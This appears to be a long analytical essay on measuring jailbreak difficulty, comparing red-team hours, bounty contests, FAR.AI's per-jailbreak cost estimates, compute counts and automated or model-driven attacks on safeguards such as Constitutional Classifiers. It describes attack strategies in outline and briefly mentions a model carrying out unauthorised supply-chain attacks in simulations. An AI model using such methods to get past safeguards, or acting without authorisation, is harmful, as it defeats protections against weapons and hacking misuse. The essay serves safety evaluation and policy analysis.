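OpenAI put more work into the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, which had the much higher refusal rate given above. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, to check whether the model had learned to do more than recognize familiar attacks. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. That should make it less likely that an existing attack will succeed in ten minutes, at least if OpenAI knows about the attack.

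However, refusal rates can't be converted into hours, and OpenAI's launch announcements for Astra give no time to jailbreak. AISI published a post about Astra in September 2026, but it is about supply-chain attacks that the model carried out without authorisation in simulations. No AISI post title up to 26 October mentions a time to jailbreak for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 shouldn't be applied to these models, because safeguards differ so much between developers and releases.

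### Thousands of pooled hours

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers appear to have withstood far more than six or seven hours of work. For two months, the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the classifiers. The 183 active participants spent a combined total of more than 3,000 hours trying, but none met the ten-question standard described earlier.

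The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be a practical product, and Anthropic then built a more permissive version. The bounty result therefore doesn't apply directly to the version customers could have used.

Anthropic tested the newer version in a public demonstration in February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Together, the 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed all eight levels, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak. The others relied on several separate jailbreaks or on one that fell slightly short of universal. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

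Cunningham and colleagues tested the next generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, with about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, as defined earlier. That is about 0.005 per thousand queries, roughly a quarter of the rate for the older classifiers. Because testers found only one, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

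OpenAI reported that partners including AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. This was commissioned testing, not a prize contest with a single winning condition, so the hours can't be matched to a single result.

| Test | Participants | Pooled hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty, prototype classifiers | 183 | Over 3,000 | No universal jailbreak |
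| Anthropic's public demonstration | 339 | About 3,700 | One fully universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Red-teamers, number not given here | About 1,700 | One high-risk vulnerability |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's external partners | About 5,000 | No single pass-or-fail result |

The GPT-5 total of 5,000 hours measures how much testing OpenAI arranged, not how long the model lasted before anyone jailbroke it. Davies says that AISI found and reported a number of attacks when it worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, and AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The 5,000 hours therefore include successful attacks, and we can infer very little from the total about how long any of them took to develop.

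### Why pooled hours don't convert into expert hours

In the public demonstration, the two measures differed by a factor of at least 22. The demonstration lasted a week, so the winner could have spent at most 168 hours on it, while the pooled total was 3,700 hours. The average across all 339 participants was about 11 hours, but this is no better as an estimate of the winner's time, because it mixes people who gave up after a few minutes with people who worked for days.

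The pooled total also depends on how many people take part. If ten times as many people had joined and spent the same average time, the total would have been 37,000 hours, even if the same winner had needed 40 hours to jailbreak the same model in both cases. A company could therefore make its safeguards look stronger by advertising the contest more widely.

Extra participants make a test more convincing if some of them are skilled, because each brings different ideas. A thousand hours from people who all try the same few published tricks would reveal much less than a hundred from people who try different things. Total hours don't show how varied the attempts were or how much the participants already knew. OpenAI says many of its outside testers return for successive launches and build up their knowledge and techniques, so a short search by one of them may draw on years of practice.

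A test that ends without a success gives only a lower bound on the average time needed, and that bound is lower than the total hours spent. Suppose every pooled hour has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If a test runs for *T* hours and finds none, we can be 95% confident that the average search takes at least about *T*/3 hours. The low end of the estimated range for Anthropic's bounty is 3,242 hours, which gives a bound of about 1,080 pooled hours per jailbreak. Under the same assumption, one success in 3,700 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

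The assumption is also generous because hours aren't interchangeable. If one person in a thousand has the skills to break a system in a week, a contest with 183 entrants will most likely not include such a person. The contest then ends without a success, and the bound of 1,080 pooled hours doesn't reflect the week that expert would have needed. Davies says his team also worked with Anthropic on its classifiers, where it found attacks and helped to fix them, so experts did break defences of this kind.

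Developers could make the measures easier to compare by recording how long each successful tester worked. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this when they reported a 33-hour average for one version of their system. That average is several times AISI's figures, but the systems and success criteria differ, and AISI has often had privileged access. AISI has since developed an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes human hours harder to interpret.

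### How GPT-5 "fell" within a day

Within a day of GPT-5's release, outside security companies announced they had jailbroken it. One of them, NeuralTrust, had gotten it to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. This looked like an embarrassing failure after 5,000 hours of red-teaming.

However, the companies were counting single answers, not universal jailbreaks. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 69 independent attempts have a 50% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. At one attempt a minute, that takes a little over an hour.

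The subject of the request also matters. OpenAI's heaviest safeguards for GPT-5 covered biological and chemical weapons, not petrol bombs. AISI's ten-minute result for less protected requests suggests that a quick success with the petrol bomb request was to be expected. An outside group getting reliable answers to a series of questions about biological weapons in a day would have been much more alarming.

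## How much money does it take to find a jailbreak?

On FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200.

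### How the search worked

Timm and colleagues made 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by randomly combining their 67 techniques. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. All the candidates were static.

The researchers tested the candidates on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests were technical ones that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler ones with an obviously harmful purpose.

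Sending every request with every candidate to four models would have taken about 2.2 million prompts. To save money, the researchers tested in three stages and dropped weak candidates early.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage took only 240,000 prompts. The researchers judged each domain separately, so a candidate could advance in chemistry after failing in hacking. They counted a candidate as universal if it passed the last stage in any domain.

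Three automated evaluators scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to pass all three. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, their combined verdicts wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67% and fail.

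The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, an earlier model, did pass. The evaluators probably recognise full, detailed answers more reliably than thin ones. Still, the search probably found more working jailbreaks than the evaluators counted, especially in biology.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost, random search |
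|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The search also found nothing on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 sometimes answered without a jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each of the 180 technical requests ten times, it answered 15 of them at least once. The other three models in the table answered two between them.

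Random search found no universal biological jailbreak even on the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because of an extra layer of blocking. When the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's API rejected at least 97% of the biological ones before the model wrote anything, but none of those about hacking, explosives, or radiological and nuclear weapons.

The interface for Fable 5, one of the two strongest models, rejected every request in all five domains. The interface for Sol, the other, rejected most requests about biology and hacking but at most a fifth of those in any other domain, so Sol's own refusals or checks on its answers must have stopped nearly all the rest.

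It took $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support this, because neither the random nor the expert candidates included a universal jailbreak for biology.

These prices predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and a new release can raise or lower them. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 in each of the other domains.

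Tests of later models report success rates instead of prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model tested in November 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4%. These rates are for single attempts, so they can't be converted into the price of a jailbreak that works across a whole domain.

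### From a bill to a price

The average cost of a jailbreak is the cost of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that work. Grok's 63 jailbreaks cost an average of $58 each, so testing all 1,000 candidates cost about $3,650, or $3.65 per candidate. About one candidate in 16 worked, and 16 times $3.65 is about $58.

For Gemini, the same calculation gives about $5.00 per candidate and one success in 56 candidates. Gemini's jailbreaks cost 4.8 times as much as Grok's, partly because working candidates were 3.5 times rarer and partly because each candidate cost 1.4 times as much to test. Only the first reflects stronger safeguards, so a company could look more secure on this measure by raising its prices.

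The ranking of these two models is unlikely to be due to chance. With 63 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate against Grok is probably between 5% and 8%, which means a cost of $46 to $74 per jailbreak. The 18 successes against Gemini give a range of about $180 to $440. These ranges are somewhat too narrow, because many candidates share techniques and so tend to succeed or fail together.

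An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success needs to spend more than the average. If each candidate has a 6.3% chance of working, 36 candidates give a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. That would cost about $130 on Grok. The same 90% chance on Gemini would take 127 candidates and cost about $635.

Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who wants a jailbreak for one domain and stops after finding it. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that passes then gets a fuller test, for a total of 103 requests.

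The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting the weaker jailbreak and at most a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

| Target and method | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
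| Grok 4.5, short test first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, full test every time | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test every time | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

The short test cuts the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, because most candidates fail it and the attacker spends little on them. When the first test was a single request, the median cost across domains was $129 for Grok and $323 for Gemini, slightly less than with eight requests.

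These estimates also correct for near-duplicates, because ten working jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea reveal less about a model's weakness than ten unrelated ones. The researchers measure the similarity of two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of distinct techniques found in either, leaving out any that every candidate uses.

Suppose ten jailbreaks work equally well and every pair has a similarity of 0.6. The effective number of jailbreaks is 10² divided by the sum of all the similarities, which counts each pair twice and includes each jailbreak's similarity of 1 to itself. That is 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.56. The correction then multiplies the estimated cost by 10/1.56, or about 6.4.

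This seems too harsh for an attacker who picks candidates at random. If one candidate in 16 works, the attacker needs 16 tries on average, whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Similarity matters more after the developer responds, because one patch could stop all ten variations.

The method used to calculate cost can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists hacking as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the table above it is the most expensive of the four, at $206. The lower figure is what FAR.AI spent on that domain divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one includes the cost of the fuller test and is corrected for duplicates. All the methods rank the models in the same order, but I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking of the domains.

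### What a failed search can tell us

The price formula can't be used when a search finds no jailbreaks, because it would divide by zero. But a failed search still gives an upper limit on how common working jailbreaks can be.

If a share *s* of all possible candidates works, the chance that *n* random candidates all fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*. For 1,000 candidates, this chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 0.003. If all 1,000 fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three candidates in 1,000 work, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one success. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3/*n*. At three in 1,000, an attacker would need to try about 333 candidates on average to find one that works.

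Multiplying 333 by the cost of one candidate gives a lower bound on the average price of a jailbreak, but an individual attacker could find one for less. If the average price were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent half that would have about a 39% chance of success.

The $14,200 figure is also hard to reproduce. If each candidate cost as much to test as it did on Grok, the bound would be about $1,200, and reaching $14,200 would take about $43 per candidate. The technical report's tables list the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain where random search found nothing, even though the models have different prices.

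The bound also stays the same if the attacker uses the short test, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why. By their formula, dropping a failed candidate after eight requests instead of 103 should make the bound about 13 times lower.

FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap between models therefore depends heavily on how it priced the failed searches. The hand-picked candidates are better evidence for a gap of that size, because their success rates don't depend on the price of a query. They worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini. On Fable 5 and Sol, they had no successes in 500, which implies a rate of at most about 0.6%. Candidates therefore worked at least 75 times as often on Gemini, and more than 120 times as often on Grok, as on Fable 5 or Sol.

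FAR.AI has used the same attacks to define a pass-or-fail rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if no known or easily found combination of these attacks reliably gets practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. The bar is deliberately low. Every defence a developer would need is publicly described and already in use at other companies, so failing is good evidence that a company has neglected its safeguards, while passing is much weaker evidence that the model is secure.

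*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for any model they buy. That would push the companies with the weakest safeguards to improve, but a company might then train its model to resist these particular techniques and little else. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted findings before publication, and the researchers say weaknesses found this way are easy to patch. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly, which would make such narrow training less effective.

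### What skill is worth

The red-teamer who chose the 500 expert candidates did far better than chance. On Grok, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77%, which would cut the average search from 16 candidates to 1.3. On Gemini, it rose from 1.8% to 46%, which would cut the average search from 56 candidates to about two.

The expert could have done better than this, because the researchers required an even split across the 23 basic types of attack and the expert did not tailor the choices to any model or domain. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains than those from random search, most of which worked in only one.

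However, the skill was worth little money on these two models. Good choices can't save an attacker more than the cost of the random search, which was $58 for Grok. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that pays for 35 minutes of an expert's time. Even the cost for Gemini pays for less than three hours. An attacker who already had the software could skip the expert and let the computer try more candidates.

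The expert's choices didn't help at all on Fable 5 or Sol. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses random search had found, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of weaker model and domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert tended to do best where random search did. A strong model might still have weaknesses that neither method can reach, and finding those would require a different kind of skill.

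### What the price leaves out

The price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques. The researchers gathered techniques from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups, and added some of their own. They rewrote most of the techniques and built tools to combine them, send the prompts and score the answers.

The $58 doesn't include that labour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. Turning them into a working jailbreak search would take a programmer much longer. If it took a week at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $4,000, or about 70 times the price of the jailbreak. But the attacker would pay this only once and could then use the same tools on other models.

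The cost estimate also leaves out account bans. Trying 16 candidates on eight requests in each of five domains means sending 640 harmful requests, even before the later stages. Trying 333 candidates means sending about 13,000. The developer might ban the account long before then, and the attacker would have to keep opening new ones. An attacker interested in only one domain could send a fifth as many requests, which is still a lot of suspicious traffic.

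The evaluators checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues to argue that errors offer little protection in capable models. But Zhu and colleagues found heavier losses on an agentic task, which suggests that some of the jailbreaks FAR.AI counted might be much less useful for long projects.

All of these omissions make the estimated price too low, but leaving out adaptive attacks can make it far too high, especially for the strongest models. The researchers excluded adaptive attacks because each one requires a separate search against the live target, which would have been too expensive for this many candidates and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective where static ones stop making progress.

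A jailbreak can also be expensive because the model blocks too much. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, but it would also be useless. FAR.AI didn't test harmless requests, so its leaderboard doesn't show whether a model's safeguards block those too. This matters for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers have a deliberate safety margin. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and still answer harmless ones.

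The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework grades the ease of discovering a jailbreak on a scale from zero to three rather than in dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale is crude, but a precise-looking price can mislead when it leaves out most of the labour.

### Counting computation instead

Another option is to count the computation an attack uses. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks with the same number of queries can require different amounts of computation, because some do a great deal of calculation between queries. They therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it runs a model.

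The study tested three kinds of attack on small models with published weights. The simplest fills in ready-made templates. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The most demanding uses the target model's weights to calculate which changes to the prompt are most likely to help, and evaluates more than a hundred possible changes at every step.

Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests. For two of the models, the table shows how many requests each attack succeeded on and how much computation it used per request, on average, before it had succeeded on half of them. Computation is measured in trillions of operations.

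| Model | Attack | Success within ten steps | Computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Templates | 86% | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewriting | 98% | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | Using the weights | 36% | Never reached |
| Tulu 3, an intermediate version | Templates | 67% | 41 |
| Tulu 3, an intermediate version | Rewriting | 75% | 80 |
| Tulu 3, an intermediate version | Using the weights | 52% | 521 |

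Rewriting has the highest success rate on both models, but templates reach a 50% success rate with less computation. An attacker who needs an answer to nearly every request might still choose rewriting.

Models can also rank differently by computation than by success rate. Template attacks succeeded 90% of the time against the final version of Tulu 3 and 86% of the time against Qwen3-4B, but reaching a 50% success rate took about 26 trillion operations on Tulu and 21 trillion on Qwen. Tulu may rank better on computation only because it has twice as many parameters, so each query takes more operations. Gemini gets a similar advantage in FAR.AI's ranking because it costs more to test.

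Increasing a model's size protected it much better against some attacks than others. From the smallest to the largest version of Qwen2.5, the computation needed rose 20-fold for the attack that uses the model's weights, but less than threefold for the attack that uses templates. A developer that tested only the weight-based attack would greatly overestimate how much protection a larger model provides.

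Extra safety training also had mixed results. It made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to break with templates, but the success rate of the attack that uses the weights rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered only prompts in ordinary language, so it didn't prepare the model for the unusual text this attack finds.

The paper's published totals seem to leave out its automated judge. By the paper's own formula, each use of the judge should take about 30 trillion operations, which is more than some of the totals for whole attacks. Including the judge would narrow the gap between templates and rewriting, and might change which one takes less compute.

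For a hosted model, price matters more than computation, because the company runs the model and charges attackers by the token. Counting computation is most useful when attackers run the model themselves, or develop an attack on one model to use against another.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried that last approach, developing prompts on a very small Qwen model and sending them to a larger one that stood in for a hosted system. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15% even with more computation. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 doesn't rule out such a limit. The true cost could be $20,000, or the search might never succeed however much was spent.

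### Why AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one in every round of its testing. These results are compatible because the two groups tested against different kinds of attacker.

FAR.AI's attacker has a large collection of known tricks and tries them mechanically. A failed prompt has no influence on the next one.

AISI's testers were specialists who learned from each failure and could look for weaknesses that no existing collection of techniques covers. They also had a privileged view of Sol's defences.

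Timing may matter too. FAR.AI tested the public version in mid-July, and by then OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses that AISI had used. But earlier fixes had not stopped AISI, so patching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The same disagreement arose over GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited AISI's six-hour jailbreak as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. A reader who saw only FAR.AI's result for the model could easily have concluded that the safeguards were good enough.

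FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 applies to random search with FAR.AI's tools, and someone who hires a good specialist might pay much less. At $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200. The expert would have to charge almost $2,400 an hour for the work to cost $14,200. An expert without AISI's special access would need longer, but at $200 an hour could work for 71 hours before the cost reached $14,200.

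FAR.AI's test is more informative about attackers who can't hire such a person. Someone who downloads known techniques and tries them one after another would probably fail against Sol or Fable 5, but could well succeed against Grok or Gemini. That attacker could also switch to a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that its safeguards failed against low-skill attacks 98% to 100% of the time.

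## Does automation remove the labour?

FAR.AI's automated search couldn't learn from its failed attempts as AISI's experts did, but software can now do this too. If software does the refining that takes an expert hours, expert hours may no longer be a good measure of how much work a jailbreak takes.

### A jailbreak for $330

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated attack that develops universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

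At $150 an hour, $330 buys just over two hours of an expert's time. A person sending one query a minute would need 11,000 hours to send 660,000, more than five years of full-time work. A program sending one a second would finish in eight days.

The jailbreaks worked on biological misuse questions that weren't used to develop the attack. UK AISI scored each answer by checking it for specific technical details. On Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting strategies. On GPT-5, the average was 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, which no participant had met.

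However, the $330 leaves out most of the work. The attack took months of research to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. An outsider would have less information, because UK AISI withheld some details and released no code.

The attack wasn't entirely automatic either. It dealt only with the classifiers, so a person had to supply a separate jailbreak for the model's own refusals, which UK AISI says is much easier. The GPT-5 result covers just one classifier, so we can't infer from it what it would cost to get past all the safeguards OpenAI had placed around the model.

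The test accounts were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban long before the attack finished, and the $330 doesn't include the cost of replacing banned accounts.

### How the cost spreads

Someone who has built the tool can run it again, so the cost per jailbreak depends on how many jailbreaks they want. If development costs *D* and each run costs another $330, the average cost over *n* runs is *D*/*n* + $330.

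UK AISI doesn't say how many hours development took. If it took 500 hours, or about three months for one person, development would cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. The table also shows two other assumptions: 160 hours for someone who reproduces the attack with help, and 3,000 hours for six people working three months each (the announcement has six authors).

| Assumed hours of development | Cost per jailbreak, 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
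|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | $24,330 | $2,730 | $570 |
| 500 | $75,330 | $7,830 | $1,080 |
| 3,000 | $450,330 | $45,330 | $4,830 |

Hiring an expert is much cheaper for a single jailbreak. Seven hours of expert work, roughly AISI's longest published time, would cost $1,050 at the same wage. With 500 hours of development, the automated attack becomes cheaper than the expert only after 104 runs. If each jailbreak took an expert 33 hours, the average that Cunningham and colleagues reported for one version of their classifiers, the automated attack would be cheaper from the 17th run.

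An attacker with one project has little use for 17 jailbreaks, let alone 104. A group that sells access to jailbroken models might need that many, because developers keep patching old jailbreaks. A government that attacks several companies' models might also need that many.

The calculation assumes that the hundredth run works as well as the first, which favours the attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences against this attack. If those defences work, the attacker has to pay for more research before the next run, so development becomes more of a recurring cost than a one-off.

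Other automated attacks cost about as much to run, although their targets were often easier. *AgenticRed* (2026) puts the cost of one five-day search at $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it to rent the chips that ran the attacking model, the judge and an openly available target. Queries to GPT-5 during the search cost about $10.

The two searches in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $115.85 together and took about 15 hours. Testing the resulting attacks on another model then cost $1 to $3. Between 54% and 72% of the money went on automated judges, three of which scored every answer. Judging was also a large part of the human red-teamers' work, so automation shifted that work to paid computing rather than eliminating it.

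None of these sums include the researchers' salaries, but building such tools may also be getting less laborious. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes a goal in plain language and sets up the attacks itself. Its developers say that red-teamers usually spend weeks connecting pieces of software, and that their system ran 674 attacks in about three hours with no human-written code.

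The system's reported success rate was about 85%, but the target was Llama Scout, a model with published weights whose safeguards an attacker could simply remove. The demonstration does suggest that the week of programming assumed earlier for copying FAR.AI's search could shrink to an afternoon.

### Models as attackers

Another way to save labour is to have one language model persuade another. The attacking model writes a request, reads the reply and tries again, much as a human red-teamer would.

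In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models, which write a hidden plan before they reply, to try to jailbreak nine target models. The researchers gave each attacker instructions only at the start. It then tried to get each target to comply with 70 harmful requests, in conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14% and conclude that non-experts can now jailbreak models cheaply.

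The 97.14% figure means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. If each pairing independently had only a 10% chance of doing so on a given request, the overall rate would still be about 98%.

The results for individual targets are more useful. DeepSeek-V3 gave maximally harmful answers to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of 70). Even these figures count a request if any of the four attackers got such an answer.

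The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Hagendorff and colleagues also ran two controls. When they sent the requests directly, no target gave a maximally harmful answer to more than 4.3% of them. When they used a model without the reasoning step as the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score. The reasoning step therefore seems to have made a large difference, although the second control used one attacker and a subset of the requests.

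This attack took more human labour than the word "autonomous" suggests. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive pretesting and included a list of persuasive strategies. The attackers mostly used those strategies and showed little creativity. A non-expert could copy good instructions only after someone had written them.

A simple defence also greatly weakened the attack. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. Only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then succeeded. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, and the attacker had no chance to adjust to it.

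### Newer targets

All of those targets date from 2024 and 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. The attacker was a fairly small open model without refusal training, running on the researchers' own machines. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five automated judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

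| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The static disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of the first two models, which is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 with static attacks. Adaptive search succeeded more often, without any human help. Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" and that working jailbreaks take little effort to find, because just over half of the successful searches on the Fable models succeeded at the first step.

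Automated attacks still need someone to maintain them and pay for them. The attacker has to pay for failed searches as well as successful ones, and on Fable 5 about 19 failed for every one that succeeded. The study gives no cost in dollars, but Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the expense, after the credits ran out. A software bug stopped another set halfway.

Each of these successes is also a single answer, and the attacker can't choose which 5% of requests will work. The requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware. On hacking requests, adaptive search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8, but 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. A person who wanted help with a cyberattack would have found it much harder to get from the Fable models than the averages suggest.

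Fable 5's low score is partly due to empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the attempts with the first two types of attack, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%, although an empty reply is as useless to an attacker as a refusal.

The rise from 0.4% to 7.6% for persuasive rewording suggests that a new version can be easier to jailbreak than the last. Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Adaptive search on child-safety requests succeeded only about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and a stronger attacker wouldn't cause that drop.

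### Will human attackers fall behind?

The attacker's own ability seems to matter in all of these experiments. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how much. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models and used them as attackers in more than 500 attacker-target pairs. They tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, using two methods that imitate human red-teamers. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

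More capable attackers succeeded more often. Their success rates had a rank correlation above 0.84 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Scores on the social science questions predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuasion matters more in these attacks than technical knowledge.

The capability gap between attacker and target mattered most. Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtract the target's value from the attacker's to get the gap *δ*. In their median fit, the log-odds of a successful jailbreak are 1.5*δ* − 0.7. If attacker and target are equally capable, *δ* is zero and the predicted success rate is 33%.

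They then treat a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. The formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success for the human |
|---|---|
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 33% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 98% | 4% |

On this forecast, people become steadily worse at jailbreaking as models improve. If that's right, the number of expert hours needed for a jailbreak could rise because the experts have fallen behind, even if the safeguards are no better.

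But the forecast assumes that the human works alone. An attacker who uses a model that scores 95% has a predicted success rate of 11% against a target that scores 98%, almost three times the human's rate. With an attacking model as capable as the target, the rate returns to 33%. The relevant gap is then between the target and the best model that will cooperate with an attacker, and each new open model can narrow it. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

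An exam score is also a doubtful substitute for a red-teamer, since people use what they discover on one request in the next, which the two methods in the study didn't do. The exam measures the strongest models poorly too, because the formula treats a rise from 95% to 98% as a large gain in capability when it might reflect little more than a few badly written questions.

AISI found only a weak link between capability and robustness. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger one, but only after they left out three early Llama models that were far harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Those models had unusually heavy safety training, so they support AISI's view that a company's spending on safeguards matters more than how capable its model is.

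### Buying success with repetition

The crudest automated attack sends slightly altered versions of a refused request until one works. Earlier research found that success grew with the number of attempts according to a power law. If that were so, a developer could test a model a hundred times and calculate the chance of success after ten thousand attempts.

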